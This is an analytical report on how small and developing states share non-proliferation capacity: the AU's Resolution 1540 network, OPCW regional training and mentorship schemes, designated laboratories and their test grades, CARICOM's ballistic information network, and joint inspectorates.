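Matching has been the weakest part of the network. The Institute for Security Studies' *AU to keep building on progress to curb WMD* quotes the Committee's 2016 review, which called timely matchmaking "one of its most challenging functions". The Committee's departing chair, Román Oyarzun Marchesi, regretted that the Committee had not found better ways to do this.

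The AU tried to solve the problem by bringing states that wanted assistance together with potential donors. It met donors in Vienna in September 2015 to go over what African states had requested, and in April 2016 it held a two-day review and assistance conference in Addis Ababa. By then 16 AU members had made formal requests. In the opening speech, the AU's Admore Kambudzi urged them to use individual meetings with donors to agree on next steps. The Committee judged in its review that the conference was the first time requesting states and possible providers had come together in this way.

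The conference produced a method that other regions could copy, but it is harder to tell whether it produced much assistance. The Institute for Security Studies praised the conference as a precedent but named no project that a donor took on there. A list of the 16 requests, with the date each state received help, would be far more informative than the number of delegates.

Funding has since tightened. In March 2026, UN bodies and regional coordinators discussed sharing costs because donors had less money and more organizations were competing for it, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026). A network whose last step depends on donors will suffer from the shortage even if every contact is in place and well trained.

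### What the Committee has recorded

The 2016 review found 28% of the possible measures in place in Africa. This was the lowest figure for any UN region, compared with 39% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 41% in Asia and the Pacific, 80% in Eastern Europe, and 85% in the group of Western European and other states. But the number of African measures had risen by almost 61% between 2010 and 2015, which implies that about 17% were in place in 2010.

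According to De La Gasca, who chaired the Committee in 2024, Africa had reached 38% in the next review, completed in 2022. This was up about eight points since 2016, among the largest increases of any region. That implies a 2016 figure of about 30%, slightly more than the 28% reported at the time. The two reviews may not be exactly comparable because the Committee revised its form in 2017, as delegates recalled at a United Nations Security Council meeting in August 2025. The Committee also warns that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance.

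Africa's record has been weaker on biological weapons than on nuclear and chemical ones, as Prenat told a meeting covered in the Institute for Security Studies' *How is Africa putting resolution 1540 into practice?*. A likely reason is that the biological treaty has no equivalent of the OPCW, which had spent years persuading states to set up national authorities for chemical weapons. By December 2016, all but four of the 192 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had one, while only 110 of the biological treaty's 178 parties had named even a contact. If that explanation is right, the AU's network has worked best where an international agency was already doing much of the work of persuading governments.

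The 38% figure covers all three types of weapons, so it does not show whether the biological gap has narrowed. The AU and UNODA evidently thought biosecurity needed more work, and made it one of the two themes of a workshop in Addis Ababa on 4 and 5 August 2026. The other theme was controls on trade in sensitive goods. The African Union (2026) described the workshop as the first regional one on the resolution that the two organizations had convened jointly.

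That workshop produced a list of priorities, including national laws, competent authorities, laboratory capacity and lasting funding. Togo's plan had covered largely the same topics eleven years earlier. The organizers promised further cooperation but announced no funding or deadlines. The 2027 review should give a better idea of progress, though the Committee may have too few experts for the work. In March 2026, Security Council members were still calling for vacancies in its expert group to be filled.

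### A network or a dedicated coordinator?

The AU's design leaves a coordinator little time for each country. A full-time coordinator working 200 days a year could give each of CARICOM's fourteen UN members about 14 days, but each of the AU's 54 UN members fewer than four. A division head who could spare only a tenth of those 200 days would have about three hours for each AU country.

African states also differ more from one another than CARICOM members do. Nigeria has more than 200 million people and Seychelles about 100,000. The Committee ran separate courses for French-speaking and English-speaking officials, and some African states use Arabic or Portuguese. A single model law might suit CARICOM, but an African one would have to fit several legal traditions.

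A loose network can also add to the work it was meant to share. In Arms Control Law's account of the December 2016 seminar, one speaker after another from international organizations presented similar programs and sought a national contact for each. The seminar centered on a 95-page directory of organizations offering help to Africa. A large government can assign a different official to each program, but in a small one the same person may be the contact for all of them. The blog post argues that donors should insist on one integrated office per country for all disarmament and non-proliferation work.

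Supporters of the network reply that it can last longer than any one post. Kambudzi argued that no effort would have lasting impact without national ownership and leadership, and a contact inside the government is closer than a regional official can be to the ministries that draft laws and control borders. The Institute for Security Studies gives a similar endorsement in *Preventing criminals from acquiring WMDs is a priority for Africa*, crediting the AU with "tangible success" in bringing sub-regional communities and UNREC together. The institute is part of the network, so its praise needs some independent support.

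The AU's work on Resolution 1540 has continued through changes of personnel and office. In *Capacity Building on CBRN Risk Mitigation within the Framework of UNSCR 1540*, Chiradza (2023) spoke for the AU as its director of governance and conflict prevention at a December 2023 event held with the African nuclear energy commission and an EU program. At the 2026 workshop, the AU's representative was Jocelyne Nahimana, who headed a division for disarming former fighters and reforming security forces. Expertise has also moved around the network. Einas Mohammed presented the AU's programs at the 2016 seminar and was UNODA's coordinator for Africa by 2024. Jiaming Miao held that post by 2026.

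But the UN's decision to appoint its own coordinator for Africa somewhat weakens the case for relying on contact points alone. Africa now has both, and it would be difficult to attribute later progress to one or the other.

Records of what happens after people leave would help show which of the two views is right. If the network preserves expertise, a government that loses its point of contact should name a successor quickly, and its pending requests should remain active. If a dedicated coordinator matters more, requests should move faster while the coordinator's post is filled and stall when it is vacant. The 1540 Committee receives both the names and the requests, so it could check this without country visits.

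Comparing states of similar size would also be fairer than comparing whole continents. Africa has five island states with fewer than 1.5 million people: Cabo Verde, Comoros, Mauritius, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Seychelles. By August 2015, all of them except Comoros had sent a first report, as had every CARICOM member of the UN except Haiti. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions, and most of the Caribbean reports came before CARICOM had a coordinator. A better comparison would track the same states' laws, licensing offices and trained staff for several years after outside support ended.

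## Regional training under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The OPCW trains officials from small states in groups, because few of these states have enough people to fill a class. For a course in Barbados in February 2026, it offered to pay for up to 20 specialists from the Caribbean, according to OPCW's *Training Course for Caribbean States Parties* (2025). Ten states had attended the previous year's course, so a similar turnout would mean two seats each. A government training two people on its own would still need instructors, protective suits, detectors and sampling kits, and two trainees are too few for a realistic exercise. The shared courses teach officials practical skills for dealing with an accident, writing a law or receiving an inspector, and Barbados has used some of these skills in real incidents. Participants do not gain the right to inspect plants in other countries. There is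 also little published evidence of what they can still do a year later.

Language limits who can share a course. OPCW's *Update on Events Organised by the Technical Secretariat* (2025) lists an advanced emergency course in Buenos Aires in September 2024, nominally for all of Latin America and the Caribbean. The instructors taught in Spanish, and none of the 13 states attending belonged to CARICOM. The Barbados course was in English only. Its organizers preferred candidates who had already completed one of the OPCW's full training cycles for first responders, and English speakers may have to travel far to do so. Barbados, for example, took part in a basic course in Germany in October 2024.

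### Emergencies, laws and declarations

Emergency response courses are for the firefighters, police officers and soldiers who reach a chemical spill or attack first. Legal and customs courses are for people who draft laws or check cargo, and courses on declarations and inspections are for national authorities and chemical companies. These skills do not transfer easily, so a firefighter who can take a sample in a contaminated building would still need to learn how to check a factory's production records.

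| Course | Main subject | Participants | States | Average per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, December 2021 | Chemical security law | 53 | 23 | 2.3 |
| Port Vila, Vanuatu, September 2024 | Customs control | 28 | 16 | 1.8 |
| Luanda, Angola, December 2024 | Customs training | 39 | 9 | 4.3 |
| Jinja, Uganda, December 2024 | Emergency response | 35 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Lima, Peru, December 2024 | The treaty's duties in general | 60 | 26 | 2.3 |

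Attendance at the Port Vila event, which included 13 Pacific island states, shows how few people such countries send. The Luanda workshop, for Portuguese-speaking countries, covered teaching methods for customs academies. Instructors trained there can teach colleagues at home, where participants at the Belize seminar had wanted customs training to take place.

Legal training has a mixed record. OPCW (2021) reports that officials from eight CARICOM members joined the online course on chemical security law. A legal officer from Trinidad and Tobago's foreign ministry said the course responded to needs the region had identified. In July 2026 that ministry was still acting as the national authority while it waited for a law to establish one formally, according to its *Opening Remarks by the Honourable Minister of Foreign and CARICOM Affairs* (2026). Officials from the four CARICOM members that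 had complete legislation by July 2025 also took the course. The course may have had little to do with these different results.

The OPCW also gives legal help to individual states. In September 2024 it reviewed a draft law with five officials from São Tomé and Príncipe, and two months later it commented on a draft from Seychelles. According to the OPCW, the following year it hosted four senior decision-makers from one country and advised their delegation on how to argue for a bill. When a draft has stalled in a ministry, persuading four influential people may well do more to advance it than training another lawyer.

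### The Caribbean courses since the Cricket World Cup

The Caribbean's chemical weapons courses, like CARICOM's shared coordinator, grew out of security planning for the 2007 Cricket World Cup. *Jamaica hosts Nobel Peace Prize Winners for regional Chemical Weapons Training*, a British government news story from October 2013, credits the tournament with prompting the OPCW's first regional training there. Barbados joined the CWC in 2007. Britain has supported the training since 2008, and by 2013 it was annual. The 2013 course took place in Runaway Bay, Jamaica. The group then consisted of ten states and representatives of CARICOM and the Caribbean Disaster Emergency Management Agency.

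At earlier events, governments worked mainly on national plans for a chemical incident and on how to receive foreign help after one. Searchlight's *Ten Caribbean states in UK-supported chemical warfare agents detection and identification training* (2025) describes a more practical course in Barbados in February 2025, the first in the region for two years. Most of the twelve agencies that took part were police forces, fire services or military units, but Antigua and Barbuda sent staff from its Department of Analytical Services, and Saint Kitts and Nevis sent staff from its Bureau of Standards.

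Barbados hosted the course again from 23 to 27 February 2026. The Caribbean has no known chemical weapons, and at the opening Clive Rowland of Britain's Ministry of Defence said that the threat in Barbados was "not at all" prevalent. In Barbados Today's *Caribbean ports face chemical risks despite no domestic threat*, Anthony Headley, who directs the Environmental Protection Department, justified the training by pointing to dangerous cargo passing through the region's ports, chlorine at water treatment works and pesticides on farms. He also made the dual-benefit argument, which is stronger for this training than for export control laws because a fire service can use nearly everything its staff learn.

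### Five days in Bridgetown

In the provisional timetable from the OPCW's call for nominations, Monday begins with an opening ceremony, followed by talks on the treaty, chemical warfare agents and protective equipment. Participants then spend two hours practising how to put on protective gear, work in it and take it off. Removing it takes practice because a contaminated suit can poison the person inside. The organizers warned candidates that they would need to be fit enough to wear suits for several hours a day.

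On Tuesday, participants first learned how to recognize a chemical release by sight and divide the site into zones that keep unprotected people away from the contamination. They then learned the roles in a sampling team, the contents of a kit and how to collect a sample, and practiced for nearly three hours.

On Wednesday, participants spent an hour learning about detection devices and another using them in the field. They also filled in chain-of-custody forms, which record everyone who has held a sample. Without that record, a court or government could argue that someone had switched or contaminated the sample. Participants spent the afternoon on sampling procedures.

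Thursday's timetable had half an hour on designated laboratories, then decontamination and three and a half hours of sampling in more complicated scenarios. Friday had a two-hour final exercise, half an hour for briefing and evaluation, and an hour for the closing ceremony.

The timetable allowed about 15 hours for practical work and eight and a half for presentations. Sampling took up more than half the practical time, so the course looks well designed for first responders. It offered much less on identification, although the course title includes the word. A detector can warn a team that a dangerous substance is probably present, but a laboratory usually has to confirm what it is.

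Headley said that Barbados had trained more than 68 people, at least three of them to instructor level. Trained staff had secured and managed the affected areas after someone found white powder at a trade union's premises, and again at a recent fire. This account is the best available evidence that the Caribbean training has been useful, although it comes from an official of the host government. The local instructors may be more valuable than the other graduates, because they can repeat parts of the course without waiting for a donor. In February 2026 the teachers still came from North America, Europe and Argentina.

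After the course, participants return to their own police forces, fire services and ministries. They could form the basis of a roster of regional responders, and Rowland said at the opening ceremony that treaty members should help one another where they can. But unlike responders, who enter a site because something has gone wrong there, inspectors have to be able to enter when nothing appears to be wrong and ask for records that the owner would rather keep private.

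### Regional meetings and mentors

Officials in a small national authority may be the only people in their country doing that work, and regional meetings let them compare notes with others who do it. The OPCW's *Call for Nominations for the Twenty-Seventh Regional Meeting of National Authorities* (2026) invited officials from Latin America and the Caribbean to Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, from 14 to 16 July 2026. The OPCW expected to pay for one official from each state. The program covered national legislation, declarations, inspections, customs training and the overlap with Resolution 1540, and included time for governments to describe their own practices and difficulties.

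Bolivia and Trinidad and Tobago co-chair the region's network of national authorities, which continues between meetings. Trinidad and Tobago's role is a little awkward because the country is a major exporter of ammonia and methanol but still has no law to implement the convention. Its minister told the meeting that the ministry had consistently met its responsibilities under the convention and that the law would remain a priority. The network can press members to pass their laws but cannot compel them, although chairing it may make a government more embarrassed about delay.

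The OPCW's mentorship scheme offers closer help by pairing an experienced national authority with a weaker one (OPCW, *Call for Expressions of Interest in the Mentorship/Partnership Programme for National Authorities*, 2025). The two visit each other within 12 months, with a three-month gap between visits so that they can act on what they learned from the first. The OPCW pays for two officials from each side, including at least one manager. Every pair must set goals for the weaker authority's organization and legislation. They can add other subjects, such as conducting national inspections of industry and receiving OPCW inspectors.

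This makes the scheme more relevant to verification than most of the courses. An official who spends several days with a working inspection office can ask how it chooses plants, what it does when a company refuses to cooperate and how it stores confidential records. The pairs can also keep working together afterwards, and the OPCW encourages them to sign an agreement to do so.

These partnerships are a slow way to reach many countries, however. In late 2024 Kenyan officials visited India and Sri Lankan officials visited Malaysia, and in the year to July 2025 the OPCW discussed five further partnerships. None of those four countries is small by the IMF's definition. A very small authority might struggle even to apply, because it must first assess its needs and write a plan with measurable results. If accepted, it must spare two officials for a visit, host another visit and help to write three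 reports.

### A mock inspection in Malaysia

General courses spend little time on inspections. OPCW's *Call for Nominations for a General Training Course* (2026) sets out the program for a three-day course in San José, Costa Rica, in July 2026. The program allots 90 minutes for participants to prepare practice declarations in groups, 75 minutes to discuss them, and 20 minutes for a session on receiving inspectors. Such a short session is reasonable for beginners, many of whose countries have no declarable plant, but it does not prepare them to run an inspection visit.

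More specialized training had moved largely online. OPCW (2022) describes a course in April and May of that year in which officials and company representatives learned to prepare declarations and to receive and escort inspectors. OPCW's *Call for Applications for an Online Training Course* (2023) announced another for February and March 2024, partly to help national authorities submit accurate declarations on time. Online courses save small states the airfare and work well enough for teaching people to complete forms, but trainees cannot practise walking through a plant with an inspector or deciding whom to call when a record is missing.

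The OPCW and Malaysia tried to fill that gap in April 2026 with three days of training in Kuala Lumpur, including a mock inspection at a working plant. Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness* calls it the organization's first in-person training on these duties since 2022. Regulators and company representatives from Asia and elsewhere worked through the steps of an OPCW inspection, from reviewing a declaration to coordinating the visit on site. The organizers also tried grouping similar countries together, which could be useful if it lets a country with one or two declarable plants work on different problems from a country with hundreds.

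Of all these courses, the Malaysian one comes closest to training for industrial verification. Participants had to connect a written declaration with tanks, pipes and records at a real site, which is the core of an inspector's work. But they were learning to host an inspection, which involves getting the inspectors in, finding the right documents and protecting the company's secrets. They also need to notice what is missing from the documents if they are to work as inspectors. People who host several inspections learn much of this skill, but it takes longer than a three-day course.

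The OPCW's Associate Programme gives chemists and chemical engineers a longer introduction to industry. The 2024 round lasted about two months and took one person from each of 29 countries, including the Bahamas. Participants trained on a model plant at the University of Surrey in England and then went in pairs to working chemical sites. The OPCW's *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025) notes that some graduates have joined the OPCW's staff. This is good for the international inspectorate, but it can leave a small country without its only trained chemist.

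### Measuring more than attendance

The OPCW's update on its activities in late 2024 describes many courses by the number of participants and the countries they came from. These figures show how widely the OPCW spreads its training, but they are a poor guide to how many trained people a country has, because they don't fall when someone leaves.

A hypothetical government that sends two new people on a course every year for ten years will have filled 20 seats. If a fifth of its trained staff leave each year, it will have about nine of them just after the tenth course. If two-fifths leave, it will have five, although its attendance record will be the same. The San José course did not accept anyone who had already taken a basic course. This shares places fairly, but many of the people trained may only replace others who have left. Hamilton found such losses throughout the countries he worked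 with.

Participants in many of the OPCW's programs rate the teaching, the content and the knowledge they acquired. For its chemical safety and security courses, the organization also surveyed national authorities and people who had attended between 2022 and 2024. Ninety percent of participants said their understanding had improved significantly or very significantly, and 96% said they had shared what they learned with colleagues. Among national authorities, 86% saw a positive effect on national capabilities or how their country carried out the treaty.

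The participants' answers are encouraging, but people who attended a free course abroad are not the best judges of its effects. Among the national authorities, 45% rated the program excellent, compared with 76% of participants, and 23% had no follow-up under way or planned. The survey also covered a different program from the Caribbean sampling courses, so it does not measure whether a police officer trained in Bridgetown in 2025 could still take a valid sample in 2026.

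The OPCW separates outputs, such as the number of people at a workshop, from outcomes, such as a new law, a new post or the share of staff who can apply a skill. It tests people in its analytical chemistry courses with written and practical exercises. A similar test a year after a sampling course would be fairly cheap, since a local instructor could run it. The mentorship scheme comes closer to measuring lasting effects because each pair must submit a final report six months after the program ends. The Port of Spain meeting was also due to discuss a preliminary assessment of the action plans that customs officials had made after training. No published results have turned up for either the mentorship scheme or the action plans. UNEG's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, an undated profile by the UN system's network of evaluation offices, notes that even the OPCW's 2012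 evaluation policy was unpublished, though this may have changed since.

For training on declarations, the OPCW may already have better evidence in its files. When one country reports exporting a listed chemical and the buyer's country reports a different amount, the OPCW records a transfer discrepancy and asks the governments to resolve it. It could compare how often a state had discrepancies, and how long it took to explain them, before and after its officials took a course. A small island trades so little in these chemicals that one shipment could distort its record, so the comparison would have to combine records from several islands over several years.

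## Shared laboratories

A police officer trained in Bridgetown to take chemical samples still needs a laboratory to analyze them. The OPCW sends its own samples only to designated laboratories, which have repeatedly passed its tests. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 of them in 24 states, all with at least 1.5 million people. All 29 are national institutions, so no region owns one, and small states depend on other countries' laboratories. This works well for the rare sample that could start an international dispute, but much less well for a drum of chemicals that a customs officer wants identified within days.

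### From the site to the report

A state with no laboratory can ask the OPCW for a technical assistance visit. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, samples also come from inspections of chemical plants, visits to storage depots and investigations of alleged attacks. The team on site seals the soil, water or residue in containers and starts a chain-of-custody form like those in the Bridgetown course.

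When samples leave the country, the CWC requires at least two designated laboratories to analyze them. The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories it has chosen, and all of them work under confidentiality agreements. This secrecy makes it harder for a government to pressure the analysts, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the choice was sensible. The laboratories report to the OPCW, which uses their results in its findings.

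Recent work in Syria shows why one round of sampling may not be enough. OPCW (2026) describes visits in November 2025 and January 2026 to eight locations that Syria's former government had not declared. The teams took 15 samples from three of the locations. At one location, a sample from August 2025 had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products, so a team returned to take four more samples to clarify the result.

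Syria did not need its own approved laboratory for any of this, and Grenada would not either. But the designated laboratories work for the OPCW, so a small state's customs service cannot simply send them a suspicious package. For everyday cases, the customs service needs an ordinary laboratory nearby or an agreement with a neighbor that has one. The OPCW trains chemists from laboratories that support customs services, and it held a course for African chemists in Athens in May 2025.

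### What a laboratory has to prove

To win designation for environmental samples, such as soil and water, a laboratory must meet three conditions:

- accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, covering the analysis of chemical warfare agents and related compounds;
- participation in at least three of the last five OPCW proficiency tests;
- three A grades, or two A's and a B, in its own three most recent tests.

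A laboratory must normally take a test every calendar year to keep its OPCW designation. Beginners can start with an easier competency test, and the OPCW's twinning program pairs each one with an experienced laboratory, and the two exchange staff.

A proficiency test resembles a real case. Atas, who heads a Turkish laboratory for chemical agents, says each participant receives two sets of three items, for instance one set based on soil and one on an organic liquid. Each set has a sample containing the chemicals to be found, a blank of similar material with nothing added, and a control with known chemicals. A compound that appears in both the sample and the blank probably came from the soil or the laboratory's glassware. Participants have 15 days from opening the samples to submit a report, according to WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, which describes the work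 of Britain's designated laboratory.

The 58th test, whose results OPCW (2026) published in March, used seven chemicals. A laboratory that identified all seven with sufficient data got an A, and one that identified six got a B. Four or five earned a C, and three or fewer a D. A laboratory gets an F if it reports a chemical that is not present, however good the rest of its analysis is. It also fails if its report is late.

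A laboratory must both name the right chemicals and prove its identifications with data. Hungary's army laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because its data did not prove any of them. This is a sensible standard for evidence that might support an accusation against a government. It also shows why owning instruments gives other states little reason to believe a laboratory's results.

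Countries take turns running the tests. South Korea's defense laboratory prepared the samples for the 58th test and a Spanish laboratory helped evaluate the reports. Britain and Brazil did those jobs for the 56th (OPCW, 2025). Participants see a preliminary evaluation and have two weeks to object. Laboratories can judge each other's competence by their grades instead of relying on each other's claims, and states without a laboratory can see all the grades too.

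However, the grades measure skill, not honesty. Most designated laboratories belong to armed forces or defense research bodies, and any laboratory can assign its best staff to a test it knows is coming. The main protection against a dishonest result is that a second laboratory in the network analyzes the same material.

### How Poland's laboratory fell below the standard

The published grades of the Polish armed forces' laboratory show how the rule on the last three tests works. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024) lists the earlier grades.

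| Test | Grade | Last three grades | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th (2021) | F | | |
| 51st (2022) | A | | |
| 52nd (2022) | B | F, A, B | No |
| 54th (2023) | A | A, B, A | Yes |
| 56th (2024) | A | B, A, A | Yes |
| 57th (2025) | C | A, A, C | No |

In the 57th test the laboratory found five of the seven chemicals, with good data for each, and missed two. One was methylphosphonic acid, which forms when sarin and similar nerve agents break down. A single C grade was enough to put the laboratory below the standard. A suspended laboratory stays on the list but receives no OPCW samples.

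Poland's laboratory found all seven chemicals in the next test, but the OPCW did not grade it because it had entered as a trial participant. The C will count until the laboratory has taken three more graded tests. At two tests a year, that will take about a year and a half even if everything goes well.

Poland was also somewhat unlucky in its test, the 57th. According to OPCW (2025), at least 11 of the 16 regular participants that reported on time missed the same chemical, and only four of the 16 got an A or a B. In the 58th test, 20 of 25 got an A or a B. A designated laboratory normally needs only one test a year, so its standing can depend on which one it enters.

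According to the March 2026 list, four laboratories are suspended. They are almost certainly those of Poland, Romania and Japan and one of India's two, because these are the only four with grades below the standard.

### Where the laboratories are

Sorted by the OPCW's regional groups, the March 2026 list looks like this:

| Regional group | Laboratories | States | Grades below the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
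| Western Europe and others | 14 | 13 | 0 |
| Asia | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With four suspended, 25 laboratories could receive samples. The number was 18 in July 2019, when OPCW (2019) counted 22 laboratories, four of them suspended, and 29 in August 2024. The network has grown since 2019, but it can lose several members in a single year.

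The Eastern European row shows an advantage of a worldwide pool over a regional one. The region's only two laboratories with adequate grades were Russian, so a neighbor that did not trust Russian analysis would have no suitable laboratory in a regional pool. The OPCW, however, can send samples anywhere in the network.

Singapore's laboratory, part of the defense research organization DSO, is usually cited as proof that a small, rich state can qualify alone, although Singapore's population of about six million is four times the IMF's limit for a small state. Finland and Norway, which also have designated laboratories, have slightly fewer people. The Singapore laboratory's published grades from 2022 to 2025 are all A's. It also appears in the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024), a separate list for blood, urine and similar material.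 That list then had 18 laboratories in 14 states, with none in Africa or Latin America.

Money does not guarantee success either. Denmark is about as rich and as populous as Singapore, but its emergency management agency got a D in the 56th test. It reported four of the eight chemicals and did not have sufficient data for any of them. A Caribbean island with 100,000 people would have to do better, year after year, with far fewer chemists to draw on.

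Brazil's army laboratory was designated in 2021 and is still the only designated laboratory in Latin America and the Caribbean. It earned an A in the 56th test by evaluating other laboratories' reports, and received an A in the 57th under a rule that credits some laboratories without their taking part. Evaluating two dozen reports requires expertise, but it is not the same as analyzing an unknown sample.

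The region's next designated laboratory may also be Brazilian. The navy's laboratory got a C, a C and then a B in the last three tests. The region's chemists do not necessarily train at a designated laboratory in the region. The OPCW planned to hold its 2026 analytical skills course for Latin America and the Caribbean in Madrid, with Spain's designated laboratory.

### Algeria's short designation

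Algeria's laboratory belongs to the National Gendarmerie, a police force with military status. It got a D in 2021, took an ungraded trial in 2022, and then earned a B and two A's. The OPCW designated it in April 2024 for environmental samples only. OPCW's *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) describes it as the first African laboratory to achieve designation "since 2006", which implies an earlier one, although some accounts call it Africa's first.

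In connection with a May 2023 conference in The Hague, Diplomat Magazine reported on a 41-month twinning project in which the German armed forces' designated laboratory helped the Algerian one. Algeria won its designation less than a year later. It had already earned its B by then, so the twinning can explain only part of the improvement.

In November 2024 the institute shared the OPCW–The Hague Award. Its next grade was a B, and in the test that ended in August 2025 it got an F. It correctly identified six of the seven chemicals, which would normally earn another B, but also reported a compound that the OPCW classified as a false positive.

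Algeria is missing from the March 2026 list, even as a suspended laboratory, and was the only name to disappear after August 2024. The most likely reason is the false positive. Under the rules for biomedical samples, a C or a D leads to suspension, but the rules expressly exclude false positives from the grounds for suspension, which suggests a harsher penalty. The environmental rules probably work the same way, although the date and official reason for Algeria's removal are unclear. A second B would not have kept its standing either, since an A and two B's fall short of the standard.

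### Britain's project and the other African candidates

In 2019 Britain began funding an OPCW project to help African and Latin American laboratories work toward designation. Its stated goals included a designated laboratory in Africa (OPCW 2024). In early 2022 Finland's designated laboratory, VERIFIN, spent two months coaching African candidates. It sent them practice samples, held individual workshops on their results and then brought the laboratories together to compare experiences (OPCW 2022). Chemists from Kenya and Nigeria had a further week of training in the Netherlands in March 2024.

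An African laboratory did gain designation five years after the project began, but Algeria had its own German partner, and it is uncertain how much credit Britain's money deserves. No figure for the project's cost has come to light, so it is impossible to say what a designation costs a donor. The test results at least show how the candidates were doing:

| Laboratory | 56th test | 57th test | 58th test |
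|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, gendarmerie | B | F | Did not enter |
| Nigeria, food and drug agency | D | C | B |
| South Africa, Protechnik | C | Withdrew | B |
| Morocco, gendarmerie | Did not enter | C | C |
| Morocco, police | Did not enter | Did not enter | Trial, 7 of 7 |
| Kenya, government chemist | Did not enter | Did not enter | Trial, 3 of 7 |
| Tanzania, government chemist | Did not enter | Did not enter | Trial, 0 of 7 |

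Nigeria's progress is the best sign that this kind of help works. In the 56th test, its laboratory reported six chemicals but could prove only one. A year later, it reported seven and proved six. It improved mostly at producing evidence, which VERIFIN's coaching was designed to teach. After the 58th test, Nigeria and South Africa each needed A's in their next two graded tests. Tanzania reported six chemicals and proved none, which was close to Nigeria's result in the 56th test.

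All the candidates come from countries with tens of millions of people. Cabo Verde or Seychelles could benefit from a designated laboratory in Nigeria or Morocco, but a project of this kind is unlikely to give either country its own.

### A laboratory in the region or a regional laboratory?

Algeria (2024) told the OPCW's Executive Council that the designation of an institute run by Algeria's gendarmerie provided Africa with "its own designated laboratory". The institute was in Africa, but designation gave other African governments no say in its budget or staff and no right to have samples analyzed there. When the institute was no longer on the OPCW's list, Africa had no designated laboratory, and only Algeria could do much about it.

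The institute was still useful to its neighbors, mainly for training, which a national laboratory can offer a region's chemists whether or not it passes the tests. It helped run a sampling course in Algiers in February 2025, which included sessions in its own building on handling toxic samples and keeping the chain of custody, as planned (OPCW, 2024). The OPCW scheduled another course in Algiers for April 2026, after the F, and a two-week course for June at South Africa's Protechnik, which had no designation.

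A jointly owned regional laboratory would need a treaty or contract that settles who pays, who appoints the director, whose samples are tested first and who may see the results. Any laboratory in a CWC member state can seek OPCW designation, so it could presumably apply through its host state. It would have to complete at least three graded tests before receiving its first OPCW sample, and one bad result could stop it from doing this work for a year or more.

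A designated laboratory would be expensive for the Caribbean, and the worldwide network already covers the cases it would handle. A modest, undesignated shared laboratory for customs and pollution samples would probably do more good. The case for regional ownership is stronger where no worldwide network exists, as with a facility for testing AI chips and models.

### CARICOM's ballistic network

CARICOM has already tried to share forensic work on guns. In 2008 its security ministers endorsed the Regional Integrated Ballistic Information Network, which is coordinated by IMPACS, the community's crime and security agency. A gun leaves distinctive marks on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires. A ballistic identification system scans these marks, turns them into a digital signature and compares it with others on a server, so that police can link a shooting in Jamaica to one in Barbados.

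The network took a long time to set up. Campbell (2011), in *Ballistic data sharing could crush criminal networks*, reported that only Jamaica and Trinidad then had the necessary equipment and that IMPACS was still looking for money. The network's first board met two years later and elected the heads of those two countries' forensic laboratories as chair and vice-chair (Stabroek News, *Caricom elects board for Regional Integrated Ballistic Information Network*, 2013).

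CARICOM IMPACS's *Regional Integrated Ballistic Information Network* (2023) reports that Barbados, Belize and Jamaica were connected in 2014 through a platform run by INTERPOL, the international police organization. Trinidad and Tobago followed only in 2018, seven years after Campbell had named it as one of the two countries with the right equipment, so the delay was evidently not due to a lack of machines. In 2019 six British territories joined, using a server in the Cayman Islands as their hub.

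By October 2023, five of CARICOM's fifteen full members, counting Montserrat, were connected, along with five associate members. The others can take part by making a cast, a precise replica of a bullet or cartridge case, and sending it to a country with a scanner. The original stays in its own country with its chain of custody intact, according to Nevis Pages. In 2018, IMPACS used European Union money to train and equip four people each in Dominica, Haiti, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Suriname. UNLIREC had supplied the remaining members.

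Casting is a cheap way to share an expensive machine, but it would not work for chemicals. A laboratory can divide a soil sample but cannot copy it, and the analysis uses some of it up. The sample itself therefore has to cross the border, with the paperwork and risk that this involves.

The Caribbean network shares data more fully than equipment. Its board oversees the system and sets the rules for using it, and a technical committee advises on training and certifying examiners. This gives member governments a collective say that African states never had over Algeria's laboratory. But most of the scanners still belong to individual countries, and the clearest example of shared equipment is the Cayman server, which serves only British territories. IMPACS has also drafted a memorandum on sharing ballistic information, though it is unclear how many governments have signed it. In its account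 of the network, IMPACS gives the number of countries connected and people trained, but not the number of guns or crimes linked.

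## Joint inspectorates with legal powers

A joint inspectorate gives its staff the right to enter a factory in another country, which coordinators, courses and laboratories do not. For nuclear material, Marzo (2025) counts only two regional systems: Euratom's, which covers 27 European countries, and the one run by ABACC, an agency that Argentina and Brazil share. Small islands have a closer example in the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority, which oversees air safety for six of them. The United States downgraded the authority's rating in 2020, and the six countries had not regained the higher rating four years later.

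### From an invitation to a right of entry

An inspector's right to enter rests on five conditions:

- a treaty or national law that opens particular sites, records and staff to inspection;
- accreditation, so that the guard at the gate can check who the inspector is and who sent them;
- rules on confidential information, because a company will fight any visit that could leak its secrets to a competitor;
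- a reporting line to a body that the inspected company and government do not control;
- a consequence for refusal, such as a court order or a penalty.

A government that grants access in law but attaches no consequence to refusal has only given its inspectors permission to ask.

The members of CARICOM's new roster of ammunition experts have at most accreditation, not legal powers. They specialize in the International Ammunition Technical Guidelines, UN guidance on storing ammunition to prevent explosions and keep it from criminals. According to CARICOM IMPACS (2025), one person from Barbados, two from Suriname and two from Trinidad and Tobago spent about a year on online modules, with mentors from the Mines Advisory Group and funding from the US State Department. Their final assessment took place in Trinidad and Tobago from 25 to 27 November 2025. It is unclear whether all five passed.

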